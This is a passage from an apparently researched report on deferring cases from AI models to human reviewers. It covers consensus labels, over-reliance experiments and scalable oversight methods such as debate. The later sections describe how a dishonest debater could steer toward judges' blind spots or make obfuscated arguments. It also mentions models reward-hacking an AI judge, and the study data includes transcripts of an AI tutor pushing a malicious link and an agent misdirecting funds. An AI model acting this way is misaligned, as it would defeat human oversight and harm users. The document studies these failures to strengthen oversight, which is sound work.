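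Mou and colleagues tested their deferral network, which is designed for experts whose accuracy changes over time, on simulated experts. These followed the accuracy curves of three people who had labelled small photographs. The network raised system accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points over a standard rule that ignores time. When they replayed the three people's real answers instead, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last was too small to distinguish from chance with 200 answers per person.

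Removing all feedback on the expert's recent answers after training lowered performance by at most 0.36 points, so most of the benefit came from the pattern of drift the network had learned. This is encouraging for settings where nobody can check answers after deployment. But the network learned the pattern from training data with true labels at every step, and feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the pattern. Mou and colleagues also note that a system that rarely defers cannot detect when a tired expert recovers.

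In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) let the pool of available experts change from case to case. After each case, their method receives feedback only on whether the answer it used, from the model or an expert, was right, so it does not need to see the true label. This requires much less information than a full set of triples, but someone still has to supply it. Dang and colleagues say that expert reliability "can only be assessed relative to a consistent source of truth".

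### When consensus stands in for the truth

A designer who doesn't have the correct answers may use the majority answer of several people as the label. Suppose each person is right on 45% of a set of yes-or-no cases, the model is right on 60%, and all their errors are independent. The majority vote of three people is then right only 42.5% of the time.

To see how a fourth person scores against this vote, let $a$ be someone's true accuracy and $c$ the accuracy of the consensus. On a yes-or-no case the two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the person's score is

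$$ac + (1-a)(1-c).$$

The person scores 50.7% against these labels and the model scores 48.5%, so a rule trained on the labels would defer the cases to the person. That would lower true accuracy from 60% to 45%.

The difference between two such scores is the true difference in accuracy multiplied by $2c-1$. The gap shrinks but still favours the better judge if the consensus is right more than half the time, and the worse judge scores higher if it is right less than half the time. Here the multiplier is −0.15, so the person's true deficit of 15 points appears as a lead of about two points.

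Asking more people makes this worse. The majority vote of a panel of five is right 40.7% of the time, and that of a very large panel is almost never right. Measured against the large panel's labels, the person would score 55% and the model 40%. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) argues more generally that, when annotators disagree, more annotations do not necessarily make the majority vote more reliable.

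Accuracy on yes-or-no cases can fall below 50% when the cases are misleading as well as hard. In the study by Xu and colleagues, people scored 42% on transcripts of possible sabotage, though the questionable labels may partly explain the low score.

Shared errors cause problems even when people are usually right. Suppose everyone follows the same cue and gives the same answer on half of the cases, while people err independently on the other half. The table compares this with fully independent errors. The model's errors are independent of people's in every row.

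| People's errors | Person's true accuracy | Model's true accuracy | Person's score against consensus | Model's score against consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 45% | 60% | 50.7% | 48.5% |
| Shared on half of cases | 45% | 60% | 75.4% | 48.8% |
| Independent | 60% | 75% | 53.0% | 57.4% |
| Shared on half of cases | 60% | 75% | 76.5% | 56.2% |

In the last row, where the consensus is right 62% of the time, the person appears to be 20 points better than the model but is actually 15 points worse. The person gets credit for making the same mistakes as the labelers. High agreement among reviewers is therefore weak evidence that they are accurate.

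*Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2022) studies deferral when the people who receive deferred cases also label the training data. In its example, each person is always right about one group of cases and right half the time about the other. If three-quarters of the people are weak on the same group, a randomly chosen person is right on 62.5% of that group and 87.5% of the other. Keswani and colleagues prove that further training on the consensus labels does not reduce this gap.

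### Errors on accepted cases leave no trace

Even if a deferral rule was trained on good labels, the data collected after deployment contain no human answers for the accepted cases, because people answer only the deferred ones. If the developers of the fact-checking system had retrained it on those answers alone, more than half of its errors would have been missing from the data.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) describes the same difficulty on social media, where human moderators see only the posts that an algorithm sends them. If users invent an insult that the model confidently passes as harmless, no moderator reviews those posts, and the next training set won't show the mistake. Retraining could reinforce the error if the platform treats every decision it accepted without review as correct.

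Once a deferral rule is in use, people answer only the cases it defers, and these are not a random sample. Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced the term "selective labels problem" for this in 2017. Leitão and colleagues argue that it prevents a team from updating a standard deferral rule with data from its own operation. The standard method needs a human answer for every case. A designer could train a second model to predict what people would have said about the accepted cases, but that model would have learned from the deferred cases, which differ from the accepted ones.

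Chance results in the first few cases can also create the gap in the data. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time at a certain confidence level, and the system should accept its answers only if that figure is above 80%. The system defers the first five such cases, and the model happens to be right on all five, which has a 17% probability. If the system estimates accuracy from these cases alone, it will arrive at 100%, accept every later case at that confidence level, and never collect the evidence that would correct the estimate.

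Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until enough evidence accumulates. If the model is right on all of its first $n$ reviewed cases, their estimate is

$$e^{-\phi/n}, \qquad \phi = \log T + \log\log T,$$

where $T$ is the total number of cases the system expects to handle. With 50,000 cases, five right answers out of five give an estimate of only 7%. It takes 60 in a row to pass 80%. The extra reviews cost time, but the total loss from learning grows only with the logarithm of $T$ when the model's accuracy at each confidence level is clearly above or below what is needed.

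The method assumes that experts are infallible, so if they share an error, more reviews will only increase the system's confidence in a wrong estimate. Having reviewers audit a random sample of accepted cases has the same limit, because it fills in the missing human answers without establishing whether they are correct.

### Later outcomes and planted cases

The best labels are outcomes that do not depend on anyone's judgement of the case, such as whether a borrower repays a loan. Their main weakness is that the decision often determines whether an outcome appears. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes consulting for a small-loans company that wanted to compare an AI system with its loan officers. The repayment record showed which was right when the officers had granted a loan that the AI would have refused, but there was no such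 record when the officers had refused a loan that the AI would have granted.

Such data can still limit how much better or worse the AI could be than the officers. Suppose officers refused, and the AI would have granted, 10% of all applications. The AI could be right about anywhere from none to all of these, depending on how many of the applicants would have repaid. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the difference between the two error rates could lie anywhere in a range 20 points wide. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that narrows the range by combining data from two groups of officers who decide differently. If the range includes zero, the data don't show whether handing over those cases helps.

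A designer could use expert opinion where outcomes are missing. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tests this for calls to a child maltreatment hotline, where outcomes are observed only if a worker decides to follow up. In simulations with various kinds of shared human bias, combining observed outcomes with the decisions on which experts were consistent gave the best results, except in the method's known failure mode. The consensus example suggests that a designer should be careful with this method, because experts who share a bias can be very consistent.

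The designer can also plant cases with known answers in the reviewer's queue and record how often the reviewer gets them right. For content moderation, Keswani and colleagues similarly suggest using a small set of posts with hand-checked labels to find out which moderators are good at which kinds of post.

Planted cases have to resemble the real ones. Mou and colleagues found nine people in an image-labelling dataset who had passed its official attention checks, but whose accuracy fell by more than ten points between the first and second halves of their sessions. Checks easy enough to have undisputed answers can show that someone is paying attention, but not how well they handle hard cases.

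In principle, a designer could also use planted cases to correct a comparison based on consensus. If these cases showed that the consensus was right 42.5% of the time, dividing the person's apparent lead of 2.2 points by −0.15 would recover the true deficit of 15 points. But this works only if errors are independent, and an error of one point in the apparent lead becomes an error of almost seven points in the result.

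### Labels from better-placed experts

Some people may be able to judge the deferred cases even if the average reviewer cannot. Keswani and colleagues use rough prior knowledge of who these people are, such as which moderators write in a post's dialect, to decide whose answers should count most when training starts. They simulated two experts and two kinds of case, with each expert always right on a different kind and right 20% of the time on the other. The system reached 92% accuracy when the better expert for each kind of case started with a weight of 0.6 and the other with 0.4, compared with 60% when the starting weights were equal.

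The gain was smaller in a simulation closer to real work, which used 25,000 Twitter posts and 40 artificial moderators. Identifying two suitable moderators for each of two dialects raised accuracy to 82%, compared with 79% for committees chosen at random. The method can discover other good experts during training, but the proof assumes that accurate experts start with more than half of the weight. If the designer is wrong about who is accurate, training on the experts' own answers may not reveal the mistake.

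### Experts who can only rule answers out

On some problems, no single specialist knows the answer, but each can rule out some answers. For example, a cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure that the heart is not the cause. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such judgements.

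For each question with $K$ possible answers, the designer picks one answer at random and asks the specialist in that field whether it is correct. A "yes" gives an ordinary label. A "no" rules out one answer, and the designer checks whether the model chose it. A right answer from the model is never the one ruled out, and a wrong answer is ruled out with probability $1/(K-1)$. If $r$ is the share of questions on which the model avoids the excluded answer, its accuracy is therefore

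$$A = (K-1)\,r - (K-2).$$

With four options, a model that avoids the excluded answer 90% of the time is right on 70% of the questions, and the designer can work this out without knowing the correct answer to any of them.

An exclusion rules out one option without giving the correct answer, so it is less informative than an ordinary label. With $K$ options and a model accuracy of $A$, matching the precision of one ordinary label takes $1 + (K-2)/A$ exclusions. That is about four with four options and 70% accuracy, and 71 with 16 options and 20% accuracy. On 496 Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, exclusions gave an estimated accuracy of 10.8%, compared with 19.4% from ordinary labels. On medical abstracts, where the model was more accurate, exclusions gave 68.8% and ordinary labels gave 70.4%.

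Yin and colleagues did not apply the method to deferral, but a designer could use it to estimate both the model's and the reviewer's accuracy on the deferred cases. With four options and an accuracy of 60%, 1,000 exclusions give a margin of error of about 6 points. That is enough to detect a large difference between the two, but not the two- or three-point lead that often decides whether deferral helps. The method does not help with yes-or-no cases, because ruling out one answer is the same as knowing the other.

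Yin and colleagues generated the specialists' judgements from known answers, so their specialists never made mistakes. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the exclusions wrongly rule out the correct answer, the estimated accuracy becomes $A(1-K\varepsilon)+\varepsilon$. With four options and 5% bad exclusions, a model with 70% accuracy appears to have 61%. The comparison between model and reviewer is more reliable, because the difference between their accuracies only shrinks by a fifth. This assumes that the bad exclusions are unrelated to the model's or the reviewer's answers. A reviewer with the same training as the specialists may share their mistakes, and would then look better than the model for the same reason as in the consensus example.

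The estimate is also an average over many cases, so it can help set a threshold for a whole group but does not give the label $y$ that the standard loss requires for each case. However, Yin and colleagues successfully used it as a training signal by having software search for combinations of AI agents that raised the estimated accuracy.

### Learning from weaker judges and easier cases

If nobody can label the hard cases well, a designer may hope that a model trained on imperfect or easier data will still handle them. In 2023 Burns and colleagues asked whether a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's faulty labels could become more accurate than the supervisor. They called this weak-to-strong generalisation. Yin and colleagues explain that it could work by drawing out knowledge the strong model already has.

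A model can also outperform its labels because random errors tend to cancel out. Suppose labels on yes-or-no cases are right 70% of the time and the errors are random. With enough data, a network learns to give the more common label for each kind of case, which is always the right one. But if people consistently miss one kind of sabotage, most of the labels for that kind are wrong, and the network learns the mistake.

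A deferral rule can defer the wrong cases even when weak-to-strong training succeeds. A perfect model scores 70% when measured against labels that are right 70% of the time. A person who shares many of the labellers' errors can score higher, as in the last row of the consensus table, and the rule would then give that person cases the model had already solved. The designer needs independent labels to compare the model with the person, even if the model could be trained without them.

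Easy-to-hard generalisation starts from cases that people can judge. Sun and colleagues (2024), cited by Yin and colleagues, trained a model to evaluate answers to easier problems and then used it to supervise answers to harder ones. They assumed that judging an answer is easier than producing it. In deferral, such an evaluator could supply the missing labels for the hard cases.

Human accuracy on ordinary cases is less likely to carry over to deferred ones. In the camera-trap study, a rule trained to estimate human accuracy from the ordinary images would probably have greatly overestimated how accurately people judged the deferred images, even after accounting for their inexperience.

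A designer can partly test whether a deferral rule's accuracy estimates will hold on cases that nobody can check. The designer sorts cases with known answers by difficulty, trains the rule on the easier half, and checks its estimates of human and model accuracy on the harder half. If these estimates are badly wrong, the designer has no reason to trust the rule's estimates on still harder cases. Accurate estimates are less conclusive, because cases that nobody can check may be hard for different reasons than the hardest cases with known answers.

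## Choosing what help to give the person who receives a case

The model that defers a case can usually help the person who receives it. It has often already looked for evidence, reasoned about the case and reached a tentative answer, so passing these on takes almost no extra work. But the model deferred because its confidence was low, so its answer is wrong unusually often. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the model was wrong on 12.3% of all sentences and 39.5% of the deferred ones.

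Suppose a reviewer adopts the model's answer on a random share $f$ of the deferred cases and decides alone on the rest. The reviewer's accuracy becomes

$$f\,a_M + (1-f)\,a_H,$$

which is below $a_H$ on any set of cases worth deferring, because the human is better than the model there. Advice can help only if people follow it more often when it is right than when it is wrong. They can fail through over-reliance, which means following wrong advice and doing worse than they would have done alone, or through under-reliance, which means giving a wrong answer despite having the right one in front of them.

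If help adds $g$ points of accuracy where the model is right and costs $l$ points where it is wrong, it raises accuracy overall when

$$\frac{l}{g} < \frac{a_M}{1-a_M}.$$

In the fact-checking study, the help would do more harm than good over all the sentences only if the loss were more than seven times the gain, but on the deferred sentences a loss of more than one and a half times the gain would be enough. A team that tests its assistant on ordinary cases may therefore approve a design that does harm on deferred ones.

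### Ten groups of fact-checkers

Jain and colleagues built their assistant so that they could show parts of its output separately. For each sentence, it searched the web, selected quotations from the results, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Ten separate groups of about 72 people rated sentences with low confidence scores. One group worked unaided, and eight saw different parts of the output. The last group saw two full fact-checks, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not.

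The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 deferred sentences for five of the groups.

| What raters saw | All | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two opposing fact-checks | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

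The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. One caption in the paper gives unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but the detailed results give 67.3%, which is also consistent with the breakdown by whether the model was right.

Quoted evidence was the only help that significantly raised overall accuracy. It raised accuracy by eight points where the model was right and did not measurably lower it where the model was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may have been sound even when the model drew the wrong conclusion from them, so a rater who read them could still reach the right one.

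Showing raters reasoning with verdicts both helped and hurt the most. On balance, it corrected about half of the mistakes they would have made where the model was right, and changed about a quarter of the right answers they would have given where the model was wrong into mistakes. These effects nearly cancelled out, and the overall accuracy gain of 2.5 points was not statistically significant. If the model had been right on fewer than about 53% of the deferred sentences, the same effects would have lowered accuracy.

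The harm occurred even though these raters had read several warnings that the assistant could be wrong. Adding the confidence score did not prevent it either, and people shown a verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also did significantly worse on cases the model got wrong. A verdict alone did not make people significantly worse on these cases, but that does not show it is safe.

Paying for accuracy did not solve the problem either. When all raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay for accurate ratings, those who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did worse on the model's errors than those who worked alone. Earlier research had found that higher pay reduced over-reliance.

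The harm from reasoning with verdicts is better established than the benefit of evidence. If the help had no effect, a difference as large as that harm would arise by chance in fewer than 1 in 1,000 experiments, and one as large as the overall benefit of evidence would arise in 23 in 1,000. Because the study compared nine kinds of help with no help, a strict standard would require a figure of about 6 in 1,000 or lower.

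Raters who saw only the search results scored 68.7%, little better than unaided raters. Those who also saw quotations selected by the model scored 73.3%, though the study does not clearly establish that the two groups differ. If they do, people benefited from the model's choice of what to quote. Software can confirm that a quotation is genuine, but confirming that the model left out nothing important is much harder, so an unreliable or dishonest model could mislead a reviewer with genuine quotations alone.

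With one reviewer per case, giving the reviewer evidence would increase the human's lead over the model from 6.8 to 12.8 points and the gain from deferral from 1.0 to 1.9 points. The 91.3% accuracy reported for the whole system comes from a follow-up with several raters per sentence, some of whom may have had practice in earlier rounds. Their majority verdicts were right on 84.5% of the deferred sentences, compared with 71.3% for majority verdicts from unaided raters in the first round.

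### Practised raters did not benefit

Jain and colleagues ran a later round with the same pool of raters, many of them by then more experienced. Individual raters working without help were now 74.1% accurate on the deferred sentences, up from the earlier round and slightly above what the earlier group had achieved with evidence. Evidence no longer made a significant difference. Raters who saw everything, including the verdicts and confidence score, were 70.0% accurate, significantly worse than those who had no help.

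Part of this loss is expected, because a better reviewer makes fewer mistakes that good advice can correct and gives more right answers that bad advice can turn into wrong ones. If practice raised unaided accuracy by about seven points, both on cases the model got right and on cases it got wrong, and raters were still as easily swayed by the model's reasoning and verdicts, the earlier gain of 2.5 points would become a loss of about half a point. The measured loss was 4.1 points, so this effect does not explain all of it. The practised raters also saw a confidence score, which may have contributed to the difference.

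The comparison does not follow individuals from one round to the next, so the people who came back may simply have been better or keener. Some had also worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks. The assistant may have taught some of them how to look for evidence, a lasting benefit that the later comparison would miss. Jain and colleagues suggest building assistants that deliberately teach.

A team should probably test a screen with both new and experienced reviewers before giving it to both groups. The raters' improvement had the larger effect on the system. In the later round, the system reached 90.3% with unaided majority verdicts, 90.5% with evidence and 88.9% with the full output.

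### Showing two possible answers

Xu and colleagues tested two other kinds of help on the 122 low-confidence questions in their test set, which GPT-5-mini answered correctly 37.7% of the time. One showed people the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. The other split the question into parts and asked people for help with only some of them. The table gives the accuracy of individual answers.

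| | Unaided | Two answers | Split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 43.5% | 60.9% | 35.8% |
| AI wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% | 20.5% |
| All questions | 28.4% | 38.3% | 26.3% |

Seeing two answers raised people's accuracy by ten points, but only to about the AI's own level. The gain was significant only where the AI was right. People adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% when it was wrong, so they were not very selective. Their accuracy did not fall where the AI was wrong, probably because they got few of those cases right without the suggestions. Another possible reason is that the second suggestion was correct in some of those cases.

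This help made the reviewers more accurate but did not improve the combined human-AI system. The best routing rule reached 69.3% accuracy on the full test set with or without the help. On the low-confidence questions, the majority's accuracy rose from 35.2% to 38.5%, which was not a significant change. The accuracy that perfect routing between the majority and the AI could achieve fell from 53.3% to 51.6%, because the group's errors had become more like the AI's.

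For example, on the 20 low-confidence questions that needed a web search, individual accuracy rose from 32% to 37%, but the majority vote's correct answers fell from nine to six, the same number the AI got right. A majority vote works by cancelling out mistakes that differ from person to person, but a shared suggestion can lead several people to the same mistake. The sample is tiny, but anyone who relies on majority votes should test the help on groups as well as individuals.

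Xu and colleagues also read the questions on which suggestions helped or hurt. Suggestions tended to help when they made the answer easier to check, for instance by giving people something specific to look for in a long text. They tended to hurt on tedious problems, such as deeply nested logical expressions, which a careful person could solve alone but for which a suggestion offered a shortcut. On some puzzles and science questions, people seemed to fixate on the first suggestion and discount a correct second one. A designer who shows several answers could put them in random order to stop people from always favouring the model's first choice, though this would not make them more careful.

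### Splitting a question into parts

In the other method, GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine parts, answered them, and flagged those on which its confidence was below 0.8. People had to answer the flagged parts, about a fifth of the total. The model then combined all the answers into a final one.

Measured by majority vote, this worked best on questions that break into separate lookups. On the 20 web-search questions, accuracy rose from 45% to 55%, while the AI alone scored 30%. People answered nearly half of the parts, such as finding the year of an event that was needed to identify a politician. On long reading passages, accuracy rose from 37.5% to 62.5%, but the AI alone also scored 62.5%, and people answered almost none of the parts. That improvement came from replacing human answers with the model's. On Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy rose from 0% to 18%, a difference of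 two questions out of 11.

On graduate-level science questions, by contrast, the number of right answers fell from six out of 12 to one. Many of these questions required considering several technical constraints at once. In some cases the model had high confidence in every part and so got no human input, but its final answer was wrong. Selecting parts by confidence has the same weakness as selecting whole cases that way, because confident mistakes never reach a person.

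On the three deception datasets, the method got all 17 low-confidence transcripts wrong. Guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so the procedure must be mainly at fault. The model should have split up the question of whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, but it split up the subject of the conversation instead. In one transcript, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click a malicious link, and the model produced ten parts about gardening, including weeds and how to deter cats. In another, an agent moved money to an unauthorised account, but the parts covered spreadsheet columns and payment checks, not whether the agent was acting suspiciously.

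An obvious fix is to keep the original question as one of the parts and always have a person answer it, with the whole transcript available. Xu and colleagues propose prompts that preserve the purpose of the evaluation but have not tested them. Splitting could still fail if the evidence of deception lies in how several harmless-looking steps fit together.

Xu and colleagues suggest that this method carries less risk of over-reliance because people answer the parts without seeing the model's answers, but they also describe an interface in which people did see them. Until it is clear which account is right, people's low accuracy where the AI was right is weak evidence that they were thinking independently.

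### Evidence, estimates and missing information

Evidence is useful only if people read it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to decide whether to accept an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. Participants could open two evidence documents on the same screen, and 64% opened both for every claim. In earlier studies with links to outside pages, only 10% to 28% of people clicked. The difference is probably partly due to the setting, since participants had few distractions, but putting evidence on the review screen takes little effort.

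Fewer people opened all the evidence when they saw a written explanation as well as the verdict and a certainty score (55% to 57%) than when they saw only the verdict and score (83%). Warren and colleagues found no significant difference in how often the groups accepted wrong verdicts, which was 35.7% on average. Explanations may therefore do less harm when the evidence is beside them. But people in the fact-checking groups also had evidence, and the reasoning and verdicts still misled them. The results may differ partly because Warren and colleagues let people ask for more research instead of having to give an answer.

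Their participants also tended to trust evidence that contained statistics, even though the researchers had removed the names of the sources. A real review screen should show where each quotation comes from.

Another option is to show only the model's estimate of the probability that a statement is true. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, give a way to decide when this is worthwhile. Let $V(x)$ be the accuracy people achieve when they see an estimate of $x$. If the estimates are well calibrated, the system would be right with probability $\max(x, 1-x)$ by following the model, so it should keep the case whenever

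$$V(x) < \max(x, 1-x).$$

They measured $V(x)$ in an experiment where people checked statements drawn from Wikipedia while seeing GPT-4o's estimates, then used it to predict how well five schemes would perform. Results from a second experiment were within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions. The best scheme let GPT-4o decide the cases where it was confident and showed people its estimate on the rest, but having people decide the rest without the estimate worked almost as well.

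This makes sense because an estimate near 50% carries little information, whereas the reasoning in the fact-checking study could be persuasive even when the model was unsure. People in the experiment underused confident estimates, mainly because they overrated their own information, and they put in less effort when the AI was confident. Under deferral, the model decides the confident cases itself, so reviewers don't receive the cases where following it would have helped them most. When the team replaced GPT-4o's estimates with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, they calculated that the best combination of human and AI would be only negligibly better than letting the AI decide everything. Better estimates alone would therefore not give reviewers much to add on this task.

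Information that the model lacks has more potential to help. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient's context did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. If a doctor's judgment and a model's prediction are both based on the same shadow on an image, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Alex Moehring suggests training AI tools to focus on information that people are not already looking at, in an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy.

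For a deferred scan, this suggests putting the patient's history and earlier images at the top of the screen. The model's verdict is the first thing to leave out, unless a test on deferred cases shows that it helps.

### Asking for the person's answer first

If a designer does show the AI's verdict, reviewers can commit to an answer before seeing it. Earlier research cited by Jain and colleagues found that this can reduce over-reliance. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) also recommends showing reviewers their first answer and confidence again, then asking them to predict the AI's output before revealing it. Reviewers can then change their answer and confidence, and the system records the change.

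People risk becoming attached to their first answer. Xu and colleagues found that, on some long-text questions, people seemed to reject a correct suggestion because they had already formed a strong opinion. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied expert players in a question-answering game and found that under-reliance reached 64.5% when an AI suggestion agreed with a player's wrong first answer.

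A person's first answer, given before they see the model's output, is useful even if it does not improve their final one. The designer needs judgements that the model has not influenced to measure error overlap and to train a deferral rule. Collecting them takes time, so a busy team could ask for first answers on a random sample of cases. The sample should be large enough to show whether people are changing right answers to wrong ones, and the team should check that asking for a first answer does not itself alter the final one.

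### Testing for over-reliance

Help from an accurate model may not improve people's judgment. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), AI fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, although the AI had correctly identified 90% of the false headlines. Fact-checks written by people did improve it.

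The acceptance of wrong advice is also an incomplete measure. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that someone who accepts an AI's answer may have reached the same answer alone. The 35.7% acceptance rate found by Warren and colleagues may include many such people, and their study had no unaided group for comparison. A test that can separate agreement from over-reliance would:

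1. Take a random sample of deferred cases with known answers.
2. Assign reviewers at random to work with or without the help.
3. Compare the two groups separately on the cases the model got right and those it got wrong.
4. Repeat the comparison once reviewers have had practice, and after any change to the model or the screen.

The third step is essential because assistance can raise people's overall accuracy while making them less accurate than they would have been alone whenever the model is wrong. Sophie Bridgers, one of the fact-checking study's lead authors, describes this problem in the talk *Scalable Oversight*.

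It also means the test needs many cases. Suppose unaided reviewers are right on 61.5% of the model's errors, and the designer wants an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point fall. Each group then needs about 380 independent judgements on cases the model got wrong. If the model is wrong on 39.5% of deferred cases, each group needs about 970 deferred cases in total. A small pilot that finds no significant over-reliance has probably not ruled it out.

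Questionnaires are no substitute for measuring how reviewers perform with the help they are given. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises research in which people relied on advice differently without reporting any change in trust. Prompts that made people think harder could reduce over-reliance even though people liked those prompts less. A team that chose the screen reviewers liked most could therefore make them less accurate.

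When nobody knows the right answers, a team can record how often people change their minds after seeing the model's output, but it cannot tell corrections from new mistakes. It has to rely on tests with easier cases, where people may be more or less susceptible to bad advice. Quoted evidence may not help with the harder cases either. It worked on sentences that a web page could confirm or contradict, but there may be no source to quote for a judgement such as whether a long plan is safe.

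## Using debate and other scalable oversight methods on deferred cases

If no document settles a question, a reviewer needs another way to reach a reliable judgement about something they cannot check directly. Scalable oversight methods try to provide one. The deferral trigger chooses which cases a person reviews, and the oversight method tries to help that person judge them well.

An oversight method can raise only $a_H$ in the gain formula, $d\,(a_H - a_M)$. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, raising the reviewer's accuracy on the 200 deferred cases from 45% to 85% would turn a loss of three points into a gain of five, but the model's 20 errors on the accepted cases would remain. A better trigger could send some of those errors to the reviewer, but a reviewer who can only guess would not reliably correct them.

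### How a weaker judge could reach the right answer

Critique is the simplest method. One model answers, another points out possible flaws, and a person decides whether the flaws are real. This assumes that people can recognise a flaw once they know where to look. The critic also needs training, which people can supervise in the same way, with the help of further critiques.

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards that model. If lies are harder to defend than to expose, each model does best by arguing for the truth where it can. Debate therefore assumes that the judge will usually side with the honest model.

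In recursive decomposition, the models split a claim into smaller claims, and split those again, until each is simple enough for a person to judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the full set of small claims can be too long for anyone to read or even for the AI to write out. The debate therefore follows a single path through the set. If every claim splits into two, ten rounds narrow an argument with 1,024 basic steps to one step.

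Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a large change to a program:

1. One model writes the change, and a second model claims that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input.
2. The first model traces the function step by step to show that the value is right.
3. The second model disputes one step, which calls a software library.
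4. The first model cites the library's documentation.
5. The second model replies that the live system runs a different version of the library.
6. A person checks which version it runs.

The person settles the dispute without understanding the whole program. This works only if the models can find the step that matters and the person answers the final question correctly. In a deferral scheme, reviewers would then need to be accurate on these final questions, which may be quite unlike the deferred cases.

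### Judges with blind spots

Asking several people reduces a judge's random errors but not the systematic ones, which a model can learn to exploit.

Suppose people answer 99% of basic questions correctly and are consistently wrong on the other 1%, but nobody knows which questions those are. If the errors are scattered at random, an argument with 200 basic steps contains at least one of them 87% of the time. A dishonest debater who learns to steer the debate towards such a step can win almost every time, even though the judge's measured error rate is 1%. A deferral trigger also selects hard cases, but they are hard for the model, whereas a debater trained to win has a reason to look for the questions that the judge gets wrong.

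Repeated checking does not solve this. In an interactive proof, a prover tries to convince a verifier who asks a series of questions. If a false claim passes each check with probability $q$, and the checks are independent, it survives $T$ checks with probability $q^T$. With $q = 30\%$, about 0.24% of false claims survive five checks. But if the person passes every false claim on 5% of topics, just over 5% of false claims survive five checks, and more checks barely reduce that figure. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for human mistakes by stating its guarantees in terms of how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly. Whoever applies the method has to supply both rates, and those rates must hold for the checks that the model's claims lead to.

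One proposed remedy gives the critic in a debate a limited power to overrule the judge. If people are wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of questions, the critic may choose a rule that replaces human answers on at most that share. The other debater then has to find an argument that holds up under any such set of replacements, including the set that would correct the judge's real mistakes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, a claim can win exactly when such an argument exists for it. To enforce the limit, the designer could freeze a copy of the critic, run it on a sample of questions, and count how many human answers it would overrule.

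The difficulty is deciding which questions to sample. Questions about one company's payment software make up far less than 1% of all the questions people are asked. A critic with a 1% allowance could therefore overrule every human answer about that software and defeat any true claim about it. Measuring $\varepsilon$ on ordinary questions also gives little evidence about the error rate on the strange ones that trained debaters may steer towards. Many of these questions have no ground truth. Designers could estimate the error rate by giving a sample to larger teams with more time and expertise. They could also raise the allowance until the system stops being useful and then lower it a little, but this wouldn't ensure that the allowance is safe, because it is chosen only for usefulness.

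Designers can see the questions their debates end on, so they can give a sample of these to specialists and measure how often the usual reviewers get them wrong. Specialists may be able to answer these questions even when nobody can label the deferred cases, because checking which version of a library is running, for example, is much easier than checking a whole program. Designers would have to repeat the measurement whenever they retrain the debaters, because the debaters may have found new weaknesses in the reviewers.

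A debate opponent may also protect the judge from being fooled. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe training a model against an AI judge, where the model learns to fool the judge into giving high rewards. Adding an opponent reduced this. The result does not show that an opponent would also protect a human judge, whose blind spots may differ from an AI's.

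### Obfuscated arguments

Debate can fail even if the judge never errs, because a dishonest debater can make an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can locate. Suppose such an argument defends a false claim in 100 steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but not which step is wrong. If the judge checks ten steps at random, there is a 90% chance that all ten are sound, as they would be in a correct argument. People acting as dishonest debaters could build such arguments for physics problems, and their opponents could not easily find the error.

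Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to deal with this. The prover splits a claim into subclaims, and the estimator estimates the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

In the 100-step example, the estimator could give every step a probability of 99%. If the steps are independent, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being right. If the dishonest prover cannot find the flaw either, it cannot identify a step where 99% is clearly wrong, so the estimator wins without locating the error.

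However, an honest prover may face the same estimates. Every step of its argument is true, but showing that one step deserves 100% hardly changes the total. The prover therefore needs an argument whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in the probabilities, a property that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. A broad set of tests could provide this stability in the software example, because the tests together support the conclusion even if no single one is decisive.

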